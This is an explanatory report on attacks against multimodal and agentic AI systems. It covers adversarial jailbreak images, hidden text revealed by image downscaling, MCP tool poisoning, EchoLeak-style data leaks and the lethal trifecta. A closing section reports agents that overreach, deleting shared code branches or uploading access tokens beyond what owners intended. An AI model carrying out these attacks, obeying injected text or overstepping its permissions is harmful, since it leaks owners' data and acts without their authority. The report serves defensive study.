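The plumber's invoice arrives as a photograph, so it reaches the language model as vectors computed from pixels. It never passes through the tokenizer, and a filter that checks the email's text misses it. How the vectors enter the model depends on the model's design.

### Three ways to connect a picture to a language model

The most common design, described earlier for Gemma 3, places the encoder's vectors among the word embeddings. A matrix or small network called a projector adjusts the vectors' length. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as the one most current systems use.

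In the cross-attention design, the picture stays out of the sequence. Extra layers inside the language model let each text token look things up in the picture:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{text}}K_{\text{image}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_{\text{image}}$$

The queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the encoder's vectors. The model adds the result to the text token's vector. Even many pictures therefore take up no extra room in the context, but their content still ends up in the same vectors as the owner's request. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision works this way.

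The third design trains a single model on a mix of image and text tokens from the start. In Meta's Chameleon (2024), an image tokenizer replaces each part of a picture with the number of the nearest vector in a codebook of 8,192 learned vectors. Each picture becomes 1,024 of these numbers, which are part of the same vocabulary as the text tokens.

Published weights show which design an open model uses, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the details of their current models private. Google has described Gemini as trained on several kinds of input together, but that isn't enough to determine how the model takes in pixels.

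### Following the gradient

An attacker who holds the weights can compute how each colour value in a picture affects the model's output. Let $x$ be the picture, $q$ the text that accompanies it and $y$ the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $y$ as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log p\,(y\mid x+\delta,\;q)$$

The condition under the minimum means that no colour value may move by more than $\epsilon$, so that people don't notice.

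Tiny changes to a picture can have a large combined effect on a model because a picture contains so many values. One of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million colour values, each between 0 and 255, and nobody could see the difference if every value changed by one level. Suppose that raising a value by one level shifts some score in the model by 0.00001, upwards for some values and downwards for others. If somebody chooses the direction of each change at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.016. If they use the gradient to choose the directions, the effects add up to about 24.

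In 2023, two teams used altered pictures to attack language models. Qi et al. found that a single altered picture could make a safety-trained model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Bailey et al. made a model with tools take harmful actions, such as emailing sensitive data to the attacker.

### Whether pictures are the weaker channel

Results like these led to an argument, based on three claims, that image inputs are easier to attack than text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can adjust them by following gradients, but can change text only by swapping whole tokens. The model represents images and text in the same internal space, so an image can have any effect that words can. Safety training consists mostly of text, so it leaves image inputs unprotected.

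Anyone with a model's weights can use gradients to search for a picture that jailbreaks it. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised pictures against 30 open models one at a time and jailbroke every model within about 500 steps. Finding a single picture that worked on eight models at once took no longer. Those models used projectors, but the same search can be run on the other designs, with some extra work where a codebook rounds the vectors. Susceptibility varies between models. In tests of pictures meant to produce a chosen output, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates above 45% on the small model Granite-Vision and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

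An attacker without access to a closed model's weights can't compute its gradients, so they must optimise the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Text jailbreaks found this way had worked on commercial chatbots, but Schaeffer and colleagues' images hardly ever worked on any other model. This was true even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model, or when the images had been optimised against eight models.

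The exceptions involved nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one had trained on additional data, a picture made for the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Training the connector separately before the rest prevented any transfer. However, a picture made using eight very similar models usually worked almost as well on a ninth as one made for it directly. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that they had failed to find transferable pictures but had not shown that none exist.

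*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the internal space where picture and text meet. As the extraction of last layers showed, two models can give identical outputs from internal vectors in different coordinates. Suppose one model computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector for input $x$. A second model uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the final weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Any attack on the input works equally well on both. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the internal vector, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the second change is typically about 1.2% of the first, and half the time it has the opposite sign.

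Because a picture is also an input, this proof, taken literally, predicts that picture attacks should transfer between the two models. Gupta and colleagues therefore need the further idea that a picture acts like a direct change to the internal vectors of a language model with an encoder attached. Their experiments support this idea. Jailbreak pictures did transfer between models whose projected image vectors had a similar geometry. Text strings optimised on two models worked up to 100% of the time on some of 14 other models, but never on others. Pictures and text therefore share a space within one model, but each model has its own space, and an attack that depends on that space tends to work only on that model.

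The claim about safety training is the hardest to check, because developers seldom publish how much of that training includes pictures. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, language models with safety training were jailbroken as quickly as those without it, but these were research models to which vision was added later. Results for commercial models are uneven. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of picture-based jailbreaks, found one method that worked on almost every model except Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two were particularly vulnerable to a different method that was less effective against the open models. This suggests that safety training covers only some kinds of picture.

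### What carries over to closed models

Later work has made jailbreak pictures transfer better between models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) optimised pictures on an open Qwen model, and they produced unsafe answers 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier method succeeded 6% to 12% of the time. All three targets were old by then, and the attack allowed fairly large changes to the pictures, up to 32 levels.

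Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, found that an attacker needs only one open model to develop an image pattern that also jailbreaks other models. During the search, they rotated, resized and moved the pattern at random and penalised fine speckle, which left only shapes that withstood these changes. They also rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of requiring an exact sequence of words, as is usual. The resulting patterns tend to contain recognisable structures such as letters, which many models interpret similarly.

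Making a model misidentify what is in a picture is much easier than making it break its rules. Jia and colleagues took pairs of unrelated pictures and changed the pixel values of the first by at most 16 levels, until several open encoders produced vectors for it that resembled those of the second. They matched both the vector for the whole picture and the vectors for clusters of patches, and varied the brightness and colour balance during the search. They then asked closed models to describe the altered picture. An attempt succeeded if a judging model rated the description as sufficiently similar to a description of the second picture.

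In August 2026 this worked 66.7% of the time on average across five recent models, from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with Claude Opus 5 at 75.6%. These results are compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' failures, because the attacker here doesn't have to overcome a refusal or dictate an answer. Encoders trained on similar pictures probably represent dogs in roughly similar ways, so a change that moves several of them towards "dog" is likely to do the same to another.

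Newer models resisted the older attacks better. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Jia and colleagues ran the same method on GPT-5.5, it succeeded 28.5% of the time, though under somewhat different conditions. Their own method raised the rate to 69.6%.

A stranger could therefore send the mail assistant a photograph that the owner sees as a receipt and the model describes as something else. The experiments changed the main subject of a picture. They don't establish that an attacker could change one digit of an account number and leave the rest alone, which is a finer task.

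Images are therefore clearly more vulnerable than text when the attacker has the model's weights. Against a closed model, text may still work better for getting past refusals, but attackers have good tools for making the model misjudge a scene.

### Writing inside the picture

An attacker can also skip the optimisation and write a sentence in the picture. A model that can read the total on an invoice can also read an instruction below it to send the owner's tax return. The attacker needs no gradients, weights or knowledge of the encoder, and the attack carries over between models because they can all read text in images. In early jailbreaks, users supplied such images themselves. FigStep, for example, put forbidden requests into pictures of text, which got past safety training that had handled typed requests.

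The separate encoders described earlier prevent typed text from becoming a reserved token. Writing in a picture can't become one either, because it doesn't pass through the tokenizer. But Ye and colleagues found that models also infer a passage's role from its style, so a sentence in a photograph that sounds like the owner may still have some of the owner's authority.

Optimised noise and plain writing call for different defences. People cannot see the noise, but software can at least partly disrupt it by altering the pixels. Writing survives almost any alteration that leaves the invoice legible, but a person who looks at the picture can see it, unless the attacker finds a way to show the person and the model different pictures.

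### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Large photographs take a lot of computation to process, so the harness or the provider's server often shrinks them first. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) used this step to show the model text that the user could not see in the original image.

Suppose software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so that each block of 16 pixels becomes one. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. If the kept pixel has a brightness of 240 and the others 20, a person viewing the full picture sees a dark patch with an average brightness of about 34, while the model receives a bright pixel. An attacker who sets the kept pixel in every block can therefore control the whole small picture by altering only a sixteenth of the large one.

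Better methods of shrinking an image blend neighbouring pixels, but they give some pixels more weight than others, and an attacker can concentrate the changes on the pixels that count more. Trail of Bits did this in the dark areas of a photograph. When software shrank the photograph, the background turned red, and black letters stood out. The attacker has to know which method and software library the target uses. Trail of Bits worked this out by submitting test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

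In their demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a command window. The agent was connected to Zapier, a service that links calendars, mail and other programs, and its default settings approved every tool call automatically. The hidden text made the agent send the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the agent Genspark. Google's Vertex AI Studio kept showing the user the large, harmless version of the picture.

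The flaw is in the preprocessing. The model correctly read the text in the shrunken picture it received, and retraining it wouldn't make that picture match the original more closely. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads and avoid shrinking images. It advises against searching for the safest shrinking method, because the attack isn't limited to the three common ones.

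### Screens

A computer-use agent takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and then takes another screenshot. Everything on the screen is therefore an input, including advertisements, strangers' posts and the desktop background. The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that prompt injection can be much worse in such graphical settings, even without altered pixels.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels in a region covering about a seventh of the screen, so that an agent that captured the region in a screenshot would write out the attacker's commands word for word. The agent's software then ran them. One set of commands exhausted the computer's memory and another opened a website of the attacker's choice. The team optimised each of these patches over 12 tasks and 12 screens. On tasks and screens not used in the optimisation,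 the agent produced the exact commands in 75% to 90% of attempts at the model's ordinary level of randomness.

That breadth had to come from the optimisation, because a patch made for a single screen never worked on a different one. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, whose cross-attention design did not protect them. However, transfer failed again, as a patch that worked on three versions of the model had almost no effect on a fourth. The threat is therefore greatest for agents built on a popular open model, because an attacker can prepare an image on their own copy of the model, post it once and wait for many agents to encounter it.

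### Sound and video

Audio encoders take in numbers that vary as finely as pixel values, so the same gradient search applies. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner demonstrated this in 2018 on DeepSpeech, a program that turns speech into text. They could take any recording and make a version over 99.9% similar to it that DeepSpeech transcribed as a phrase they chose, and the attack worked every time. They had the program's weights and gave it the sound as a file. If the recording is played across a room, the attack also has to work despite echoes and the microphone's effect on the sound.

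Attackers can also exploit preprocessing. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk on the scaling attack, lists audio transformations among the steps that can carry hidden instructions. Reducing a recording's sample rate is similar to shrinking a picture. If software reduces a recording to 16,000 samples per second without first filtering out high frequencies, a 17,000-hertz tone, which many adults can't hear, becomes an easily audible 1,000-hertz tone. Well-made audio software prevents this by applying the filter.

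Models usually receive only a selection of a video's frames, because processing all of them would take too much computation. At 30 frames per second, a ten-minute video has 18,000 frames, and a system that keeps one per second passes on 600. An attacker who could predict which frames the system keeps could control all of the model's visual input by altering only a thirtieth of the frames, and each altered frame would appear too briefly for a viewer to read. Even without an attacker, the model can miss an important moment that a viewer would see, if that moment falls between two selected frames.

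### Signs that robots read

Some robots use a multimodal model to decide what to do next, and a person can influence those decisions just by putting a sign in front of the robot's camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs to steer the decisions of a small robotic vehicle in at least 87% of trials.

The words alone were sometimes not enough. In a test with a driving system based on GPT-4o, a sign reading "Proceed" did not make the car move while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word in different colours did. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched for the best combination of wording, colour, size and position, using only the target model's answers. They assumed that the attacker knows the robot's task and system prompt and can practise on the model beforehand, which is more knowledge and access than a passer-by would have.

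*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon and Muthugala, 2026) studies a robot that sorts objects. When a sign misled the model, the sign appeared in its written reasoning 99.9% of the time, so the model had read the text and treated it as a legitimate instruction. Covering all text in the camera image before it reached the model stopped every attack. Checking the plan in a second stage stopped 85% to 100% of attacks, and a warning in the prompt stopped 75% to 100%, depending on the model.

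Covering the text in an image works for a robot that sorts blocks by shape, because it doesn't need to read. It doesn't work for a delivery robot, which has to read house numbers, or for the mail assistant, which has to read the invoice.

### Misreading without an attacker

Models also misread ordinary pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

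Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text, presumably because reasoning can't restore a detail the model missed in the picture. *StateSight* (2026), a separate test of spatial puzzles, likewise found that models most often failed because they misperceived the picture or reconstructed it incorrectly.

Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the 73% isn't an error rate for everyday use. The share also depends on how many questions involve pictures. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant progress over the preceding six months. The gap between one try and many matters more for an assistant that works unattended, because nobody is there to notice the occasional wrong answer.

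Small error rates add up when an assistant copies long numbers. If it misread one digit in a thousand, it would get about 2% of 20-digit account numbers wrong. Ordinary software can catch most of these mistakes. An IBAN, the account number used for international transfers in much of the world, contains two check digits that let software detect any single misread digit. This check wouldn't flag a fraudster's account number, because that number is also valid.

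### Where software can intervene

If an application shows the user the image exactly as the model receives it, after any shrinking, the user can see text that was hidden at full size. Trail of Bits recommend this preview even for tools without a graphical display. It does not help against optimised noise, which looks harmless at any size, and it only works if someone looks at it, which nobody does when an agent takes hundreds of screenshots an hour.

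Re-encoding changes the pixels in the hope of destroying noise. Jia and colleagues tried several treatments on 100 pairs of pictures and six closed models:

| Treatment before the model sees the picture | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Smoothing by total variation | 73.7% |
| Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
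| DISCO, a network trained to clean pictures | 58.7% |

Even the best treatment left more than half of the attacks working, and strong smoothing can blur the small print on an invoice. The attacker had also not prepared for these treatments. Aichberger and colleagues included an approximation of the agent's resizing step in their search so that the patch would survive it, and an attacker who knew the filter could probably do the same with the filter.

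The remaining option is to treat every picture as untrusted text, whoever uploads it, because even the owner's photograph of a noticeboard or screenshot of a web page contains other people's words. The harness can label the vectors that came from a picture as data, as it does with the body of an email. It can also run a separate text-recognition program and filter the result as it would a typed message. This catches plain writing, including writing that appears only when the picture is shrunk, provided the program reads the shrunken version. It misses noise that contains no letters.

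Some attacks will get through, so checking the tool call matters more than checking the image. Trail of Bits recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can lead to a sensitive action. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a verifier that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, so the image can't influence it directly. If the user asked for a news summary, the verifier would flag opening an unknown website as unrelated. It would help less with "Pay the plumber's invoice", because without the invoice it can't check whether the model copied the right account number.

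## The agent loop: how text becomes action

The harness runs a tool call with the owner's permissions, even if a stranger's words led the model to write it.

### The loop, step by step

Pirch and colleagues describe the running of an OpenClaw-style agent as an algorithm. In slightly simplified form, it has six steps:

1. The harness waits for an event, such as a message from the owner or a scheduled task.
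2. It builds a system prompt from the standing instructions, saved notes, the session so far, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. The event becomes the user's message. Together they start the message list.
3. The model reads the whole list and produces an output, which the harness adds to the list.
4. If the output is a tool call, the harness parses the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and adds the result to the list.
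5. The harness repeats steps 3 and 4 until the task is complete or it reaches a limit.
6. It sends the owner the part of the list that its settings make visible, often just the final reply.

For the mail assistant, "Forward the invoice to Dana" might take four passes through steps 3 and 4:

| Pass | The model's output | What the harness adds | Who wrote the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the mailbox for the invoice | The message and photograph | The plumber |
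| 2 | Look up Dana in the address book | Dana's address | The owner |
| 3 | Send the invoice to that address | A confirmation | The mail program |
| 4 | A reply saying that the invoice has gone | Nothing | |

At the end of pass 1, the loop adds the plumber's text to the message list of an agent that acts with the owner's authority. The text can't have influenced the search, which came earlier, but it can influence every later call because the loop never removes messages. Pirch and colleagues contrast this with an operating system, where programs that run one after another can't read each other's memory and can exchange results only through explicit channels.

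The stranger's text can also arrive earlier. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to handle new mail as it arrives, and the harness treats each email as an event. In step 2, the event becomes the user's message, so the plumber's text takes the place of the owner's usual request. Pirch and colleagues describe a gateway that restricts who can trigger the agent, but a mail assistant that accepted only known senders would miss an email from a new plumber.

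### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. Customers could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the program overwrite the billing records.

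The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that others can trick into misusing its access. David C borrowed the term for language models because people can trick them in the same way. The compiler's permission was ambient authority, meaning it applied to everything the compiler did, and the compiler didn't have to specify which permission it was using or on whose behalf. The operating system correctly confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but this was the wrong thing to check.

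The mailbox password gives the mail assistant the same kind of authority, because the harness uses that password for every send call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised it to take.

The tool call doesn't contain this information either. It names a tool, a recipient and an attachment, but not the person who wanted the email sent. Let $f(o,u)$ be the call the model produces from the owner's request $o$ and a stranger's email $u$. Two quite different situations can give the same call:

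$$f(o_1,u_1)=f(o_2,u_2)=a$$

In the first case, the owner asks the assistant to send the invoice to a certain address, and the email is harmless. In the second, the owner asks for a summary, but the email asks the assistant to send the invoice to that address. A rule that examines only $a$ has to allow both calls or block both.

The harness can do better by looking at the rest of the message list. An address that appears only in a stranger's email is a warning sign, but this also happens whenever the owner says "Send the plumber what he asks for". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checking model that works like the verifier Aichberger and colleagues suggested. It reads the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls but not the tool results. If a call names a computing job the user never mentioned, the checker therefore can't determine whether the agent found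 the name in a legitimate search or made it up.

Another approach tests what caused the tool call. MELON, a defence from 2025, runs the model a second time with the user's request masked. If the same tool call appears again, the content the agent has read probably caused it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, MELON blocked all the fixed attacks, but automated adaptive attacks succeeded 89% of the time, according to a chart reproduced in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025). The comparison fails if the attacker can make the hostile text have a different effect in each run.

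Ordinary software around the model can be a confused deputy too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an agent in a browser extension. The extension started any of nine built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Any other extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. This attack needs no prompt injection, so better training of the model wouldn't prevent it. Browsers mark whether a click is genuine, and checking that mark would fix the flaw.

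Systems that receive an agent's requests can also check facts independently. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight because its context contains a fabricated claim that the customer has paid. The booking system should look for the payment in its own database, which nobody can change by typing into the conversation.

### Tool descriptions as input

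Willison describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard for making tools available to systems built on language models. A supplier offers its tools through a program called an MCP server. When the harness connects to the server, it requests a list of the tools and receives each one's name, arguments and description in ordinary language. The harness normally copies this list into the context so that the model can choose a tool.

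This happens in step 2 of Pirch and colleagues' algorithm, so the supplier has written part of the system prompt before the model calls any tool. The text's position may give it extra influence, since Ye and colleagues found that models internally represent text as more like a system prompt when it is near the start of the context.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how a supplier could abuse this in an attack it called tool poisoning. Its example was a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read a private file and pass the contents to the tool in an extra argument. The user saw a simplified version of the call and had little chance of noticing.

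A poisoned tool can cause harm without running. In another of Invariant Labs' examples, one tool's description contained instructions for using a different, trusted tool that sent email, and the model then sent the messages to the attacker. Sandboxing the malicious tool wouldn't have helped, because its description caused the harm through the trusted tool.

A supplier can also present a harmless description when the user approves the tool and change it later. The harness can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved text and refusing any other version. It can also show the user the full description, but this helps only if the user reads it and recognises the problem. Neither measure stops the description from influencing the model, because the model needs a description to use the tool.

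### Two emails that took effect

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search put the email into the context along with internal documents. The email led the model to put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data out with the request.

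Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier looked for prompt injection, a filter removed links to outside sites, and the browser could load images only from an approved list of sites. The email got past the classifier because it read like advice to a human recipient. The filter did not catch one way of writing links, and an approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

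Displaying the answer leaked the data, so a harness that checked only Copilot's tool calls would have detected only a search. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes the same kind of leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May 2026. Cowork could email users at their own address without approval, and opening such an email could load an outside image and leak links to the user's files.

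In the Manus case of October 2026, an AI agent ran the content of an email as code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs connected the agent, Manus, to a Gmail account and sent it emails with hidden instructions. Manus recognised a plain version as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a harmless test command in an obscure encoding of the programming language JavaScript. Manus was apparently only decoding the text to display it, but the way it did so ran the command on the server. Manus warned the user afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw, and the technique no longer works.

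If that account of Manus's intention is right, the model handled the email as data, not as a request from the owner, and a code-execution tool then ran that data as a program. A decoder that can't execute its input would therefore have helped, but better separation of instructions from data inside the model might not have.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. He claims that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into leaking private data. Removing any one of them prevents data theft by prompt injection, which needs all three. The claim doesn't cover other harms, such as an agent deleting a mailbox on a stranger's instructions.

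EchoLeak had all three. So did GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes. Willison particularly worries that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. A mail tool and a web tool may each be acceptable alone, but no supplier is responsible for the combination.

External communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts outgoing network requests with fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement, but OpenAI notes that injected text can still make an answer wrong.

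Finding every way an agent can send data out is harder. Claude's web tool once blocked any address the model had composed but allowed it to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site where the agent had to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. Each choice among 26 links reveals a letter, so five page requests reveal a five-letter name, even though no single address contains it. Anthropic has since blocked this method. Any choice an attacker can observe may leak data in the same way, so removing external communication requires checking more than the tools designed to send data.

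### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. If a task requires all three properties and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, it shouldn't act until a person approves the action or some other reliable check validates it. Meta says following the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but not every consequence.

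Meta's own example is an email assistant much like the one in this report:

| Property removed | Meta's suggestion | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| [A] | Process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with the plumber's email |
| [B] | Run without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | Use of the real mailbox |
| [C] | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

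The last option inconveniences the owner least. Removing [A] is also less reliable than it looks, because a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.

An agent can change its configuration during a session if it does so in the right order. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently gives up external communication before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web could still influence the agent once it has access to private data, but the agent would have no way to send the data out. In the opposite order, the agent could read private data and then browse the web with that data still in its context.

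### Attacks with only two properties

Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security objected at a 2026 conference that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), which reports the talk, doesn't identify the research. It also quotes a version of Meta's rule that applies to Willison's three properties, although Meta's own list differs from his. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete files, but can't communicate, has only one or two of Willison's properties. A successful attack on its files doesn't contradict Willison, because he makes no claim about deletion.

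Willison objected specifically to the original diagram of Meta's rule, which marked the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, private or not, so an agent without [B] can make changes and communicate freely only where it can't affect anything important to its user's security, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

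The reply works, but it makes the rule harder to apply. If an agent with [A] and [C] does serious damage, the system it damaged must have been sensitive, so the agent also had [B]. The developer must therefore identify every sensitive system in advance. For example, an account that posts public messages in the owner's name holds no secrets, but a stranger who controls it could ruin the owner's reputation.

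Combining [A] and [B] also leaves a risk. An assistant that can only read and summarise mail might repeat a fraudster's account number, and the owner might then make the payment themselves. Meta's rule is not meant to prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta calls a lower-consequence outcome, but here the loss would be as large as if the assistant had paid.

The rule depends most on human approval when a task needs all three properties. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own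 code, so they had less reason to be careful, but the decline within sessions suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive. In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of individual requests and 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The mail assistant should therefore ask rarely, perhaps only before it writes to a new recipient.

Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models that used the checker, though the attacks had been developed against an older model. An Anthropic employee suggested that the announcement could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Within three weeks, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked 80% of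 the time. The checker makes an agent with all three properties harder to attack, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that removing one of them would.

### When nobody has hijacked the agent

An agent overreaches when it tries to do what its owner wants but goes further than the owner intended. For example, the owner might type "Tidy up my inbox" and the agent might delete 4,000 old messages. No stranger has influenced it, whereas a hijacked agent serves somebody else's goal. Neither the trifecta nor Meta's Rule of Two addresses overreach, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the risks its rule doesn't cover.

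Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents among its own staff. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic distinguishes this overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy.

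In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured overreach with harmless tasks that contained no attack. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), their benchmark has 500 scenarios, and they ran it about 7,500 times on four agent products. Agents that act freely overreached considerably more than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

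The wording of the task also made a large difference. When the prompt stated what the agent had permission to do, Claude Code never overreached in the paired scenarios. When Qu and colleagues removed only that statement, it overreached in 17.1% of them. The published percentage and significance level are consistent with 13 scenarios out of 76, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a true rate of up to about 4% could still produce zero out of 76. Qu and colleagues conclude that agents follow the stated permissions rather than inferring limits from the task. For an owner, this means that a sentence such as "Don't delete anything" is worth including, but a test whose prompts include such sentences will underestimate overreach in everyday use.

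*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, found overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. It adapts its scenarios to provoke overreach, so this figure is a poor estimate of the everyday rate.

Overreach is hard for an automatic checker to catch because the user did ask for something related. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

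## Memory, retrieval, skills and other agents

When the mail assistant finishes a task, the harness can discard the message list, and any stranger's text in it then has no further effect. The text lasts longer if the assistant saves it or passes it on, which it can do in four ways. Unlike poisoned training data, none of these changes the model's weights.

| Route | Who can write | Who reads | When the text gains trust |
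|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Anyone who can send mail or share a file | The assistant, whenever a question resembles the text | When the search places it in the context as evidence |
| Memory | The model or a memory program, drawing on anything in a session | The owner's later sessions | When the system saves it as a fact or preference |
| Skills | Anyone who publishes one | Every agent that installs it | At installation |
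| Messages between agents | Any agent in the team, and indirectly the authors of whatever it has read | The receiving agent | On arrival, as a colleague's message |

### How a planted passage wins a search

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the context before the model answers. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, describe the usual steps. Software cuts each document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. When a question $q$ arrives, the same model $f$ turns it into a vector too, and the software scores each chunk $c$ by the similarity of the two, commonly their cosine:

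$$s(q,c)=\frac{f(q)\cdot f(c)}{\|f(q)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

If the question's vector is (1, 0), a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and one at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6. A second model, the reranker, then processes the question together with each of the highest-scoring chunks and selects the few that enter the context.

The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question and does not account for the passage's accuracy or authorship. A planted passage that repeats the question can therefore outrank a genuine answer, which uses other words.

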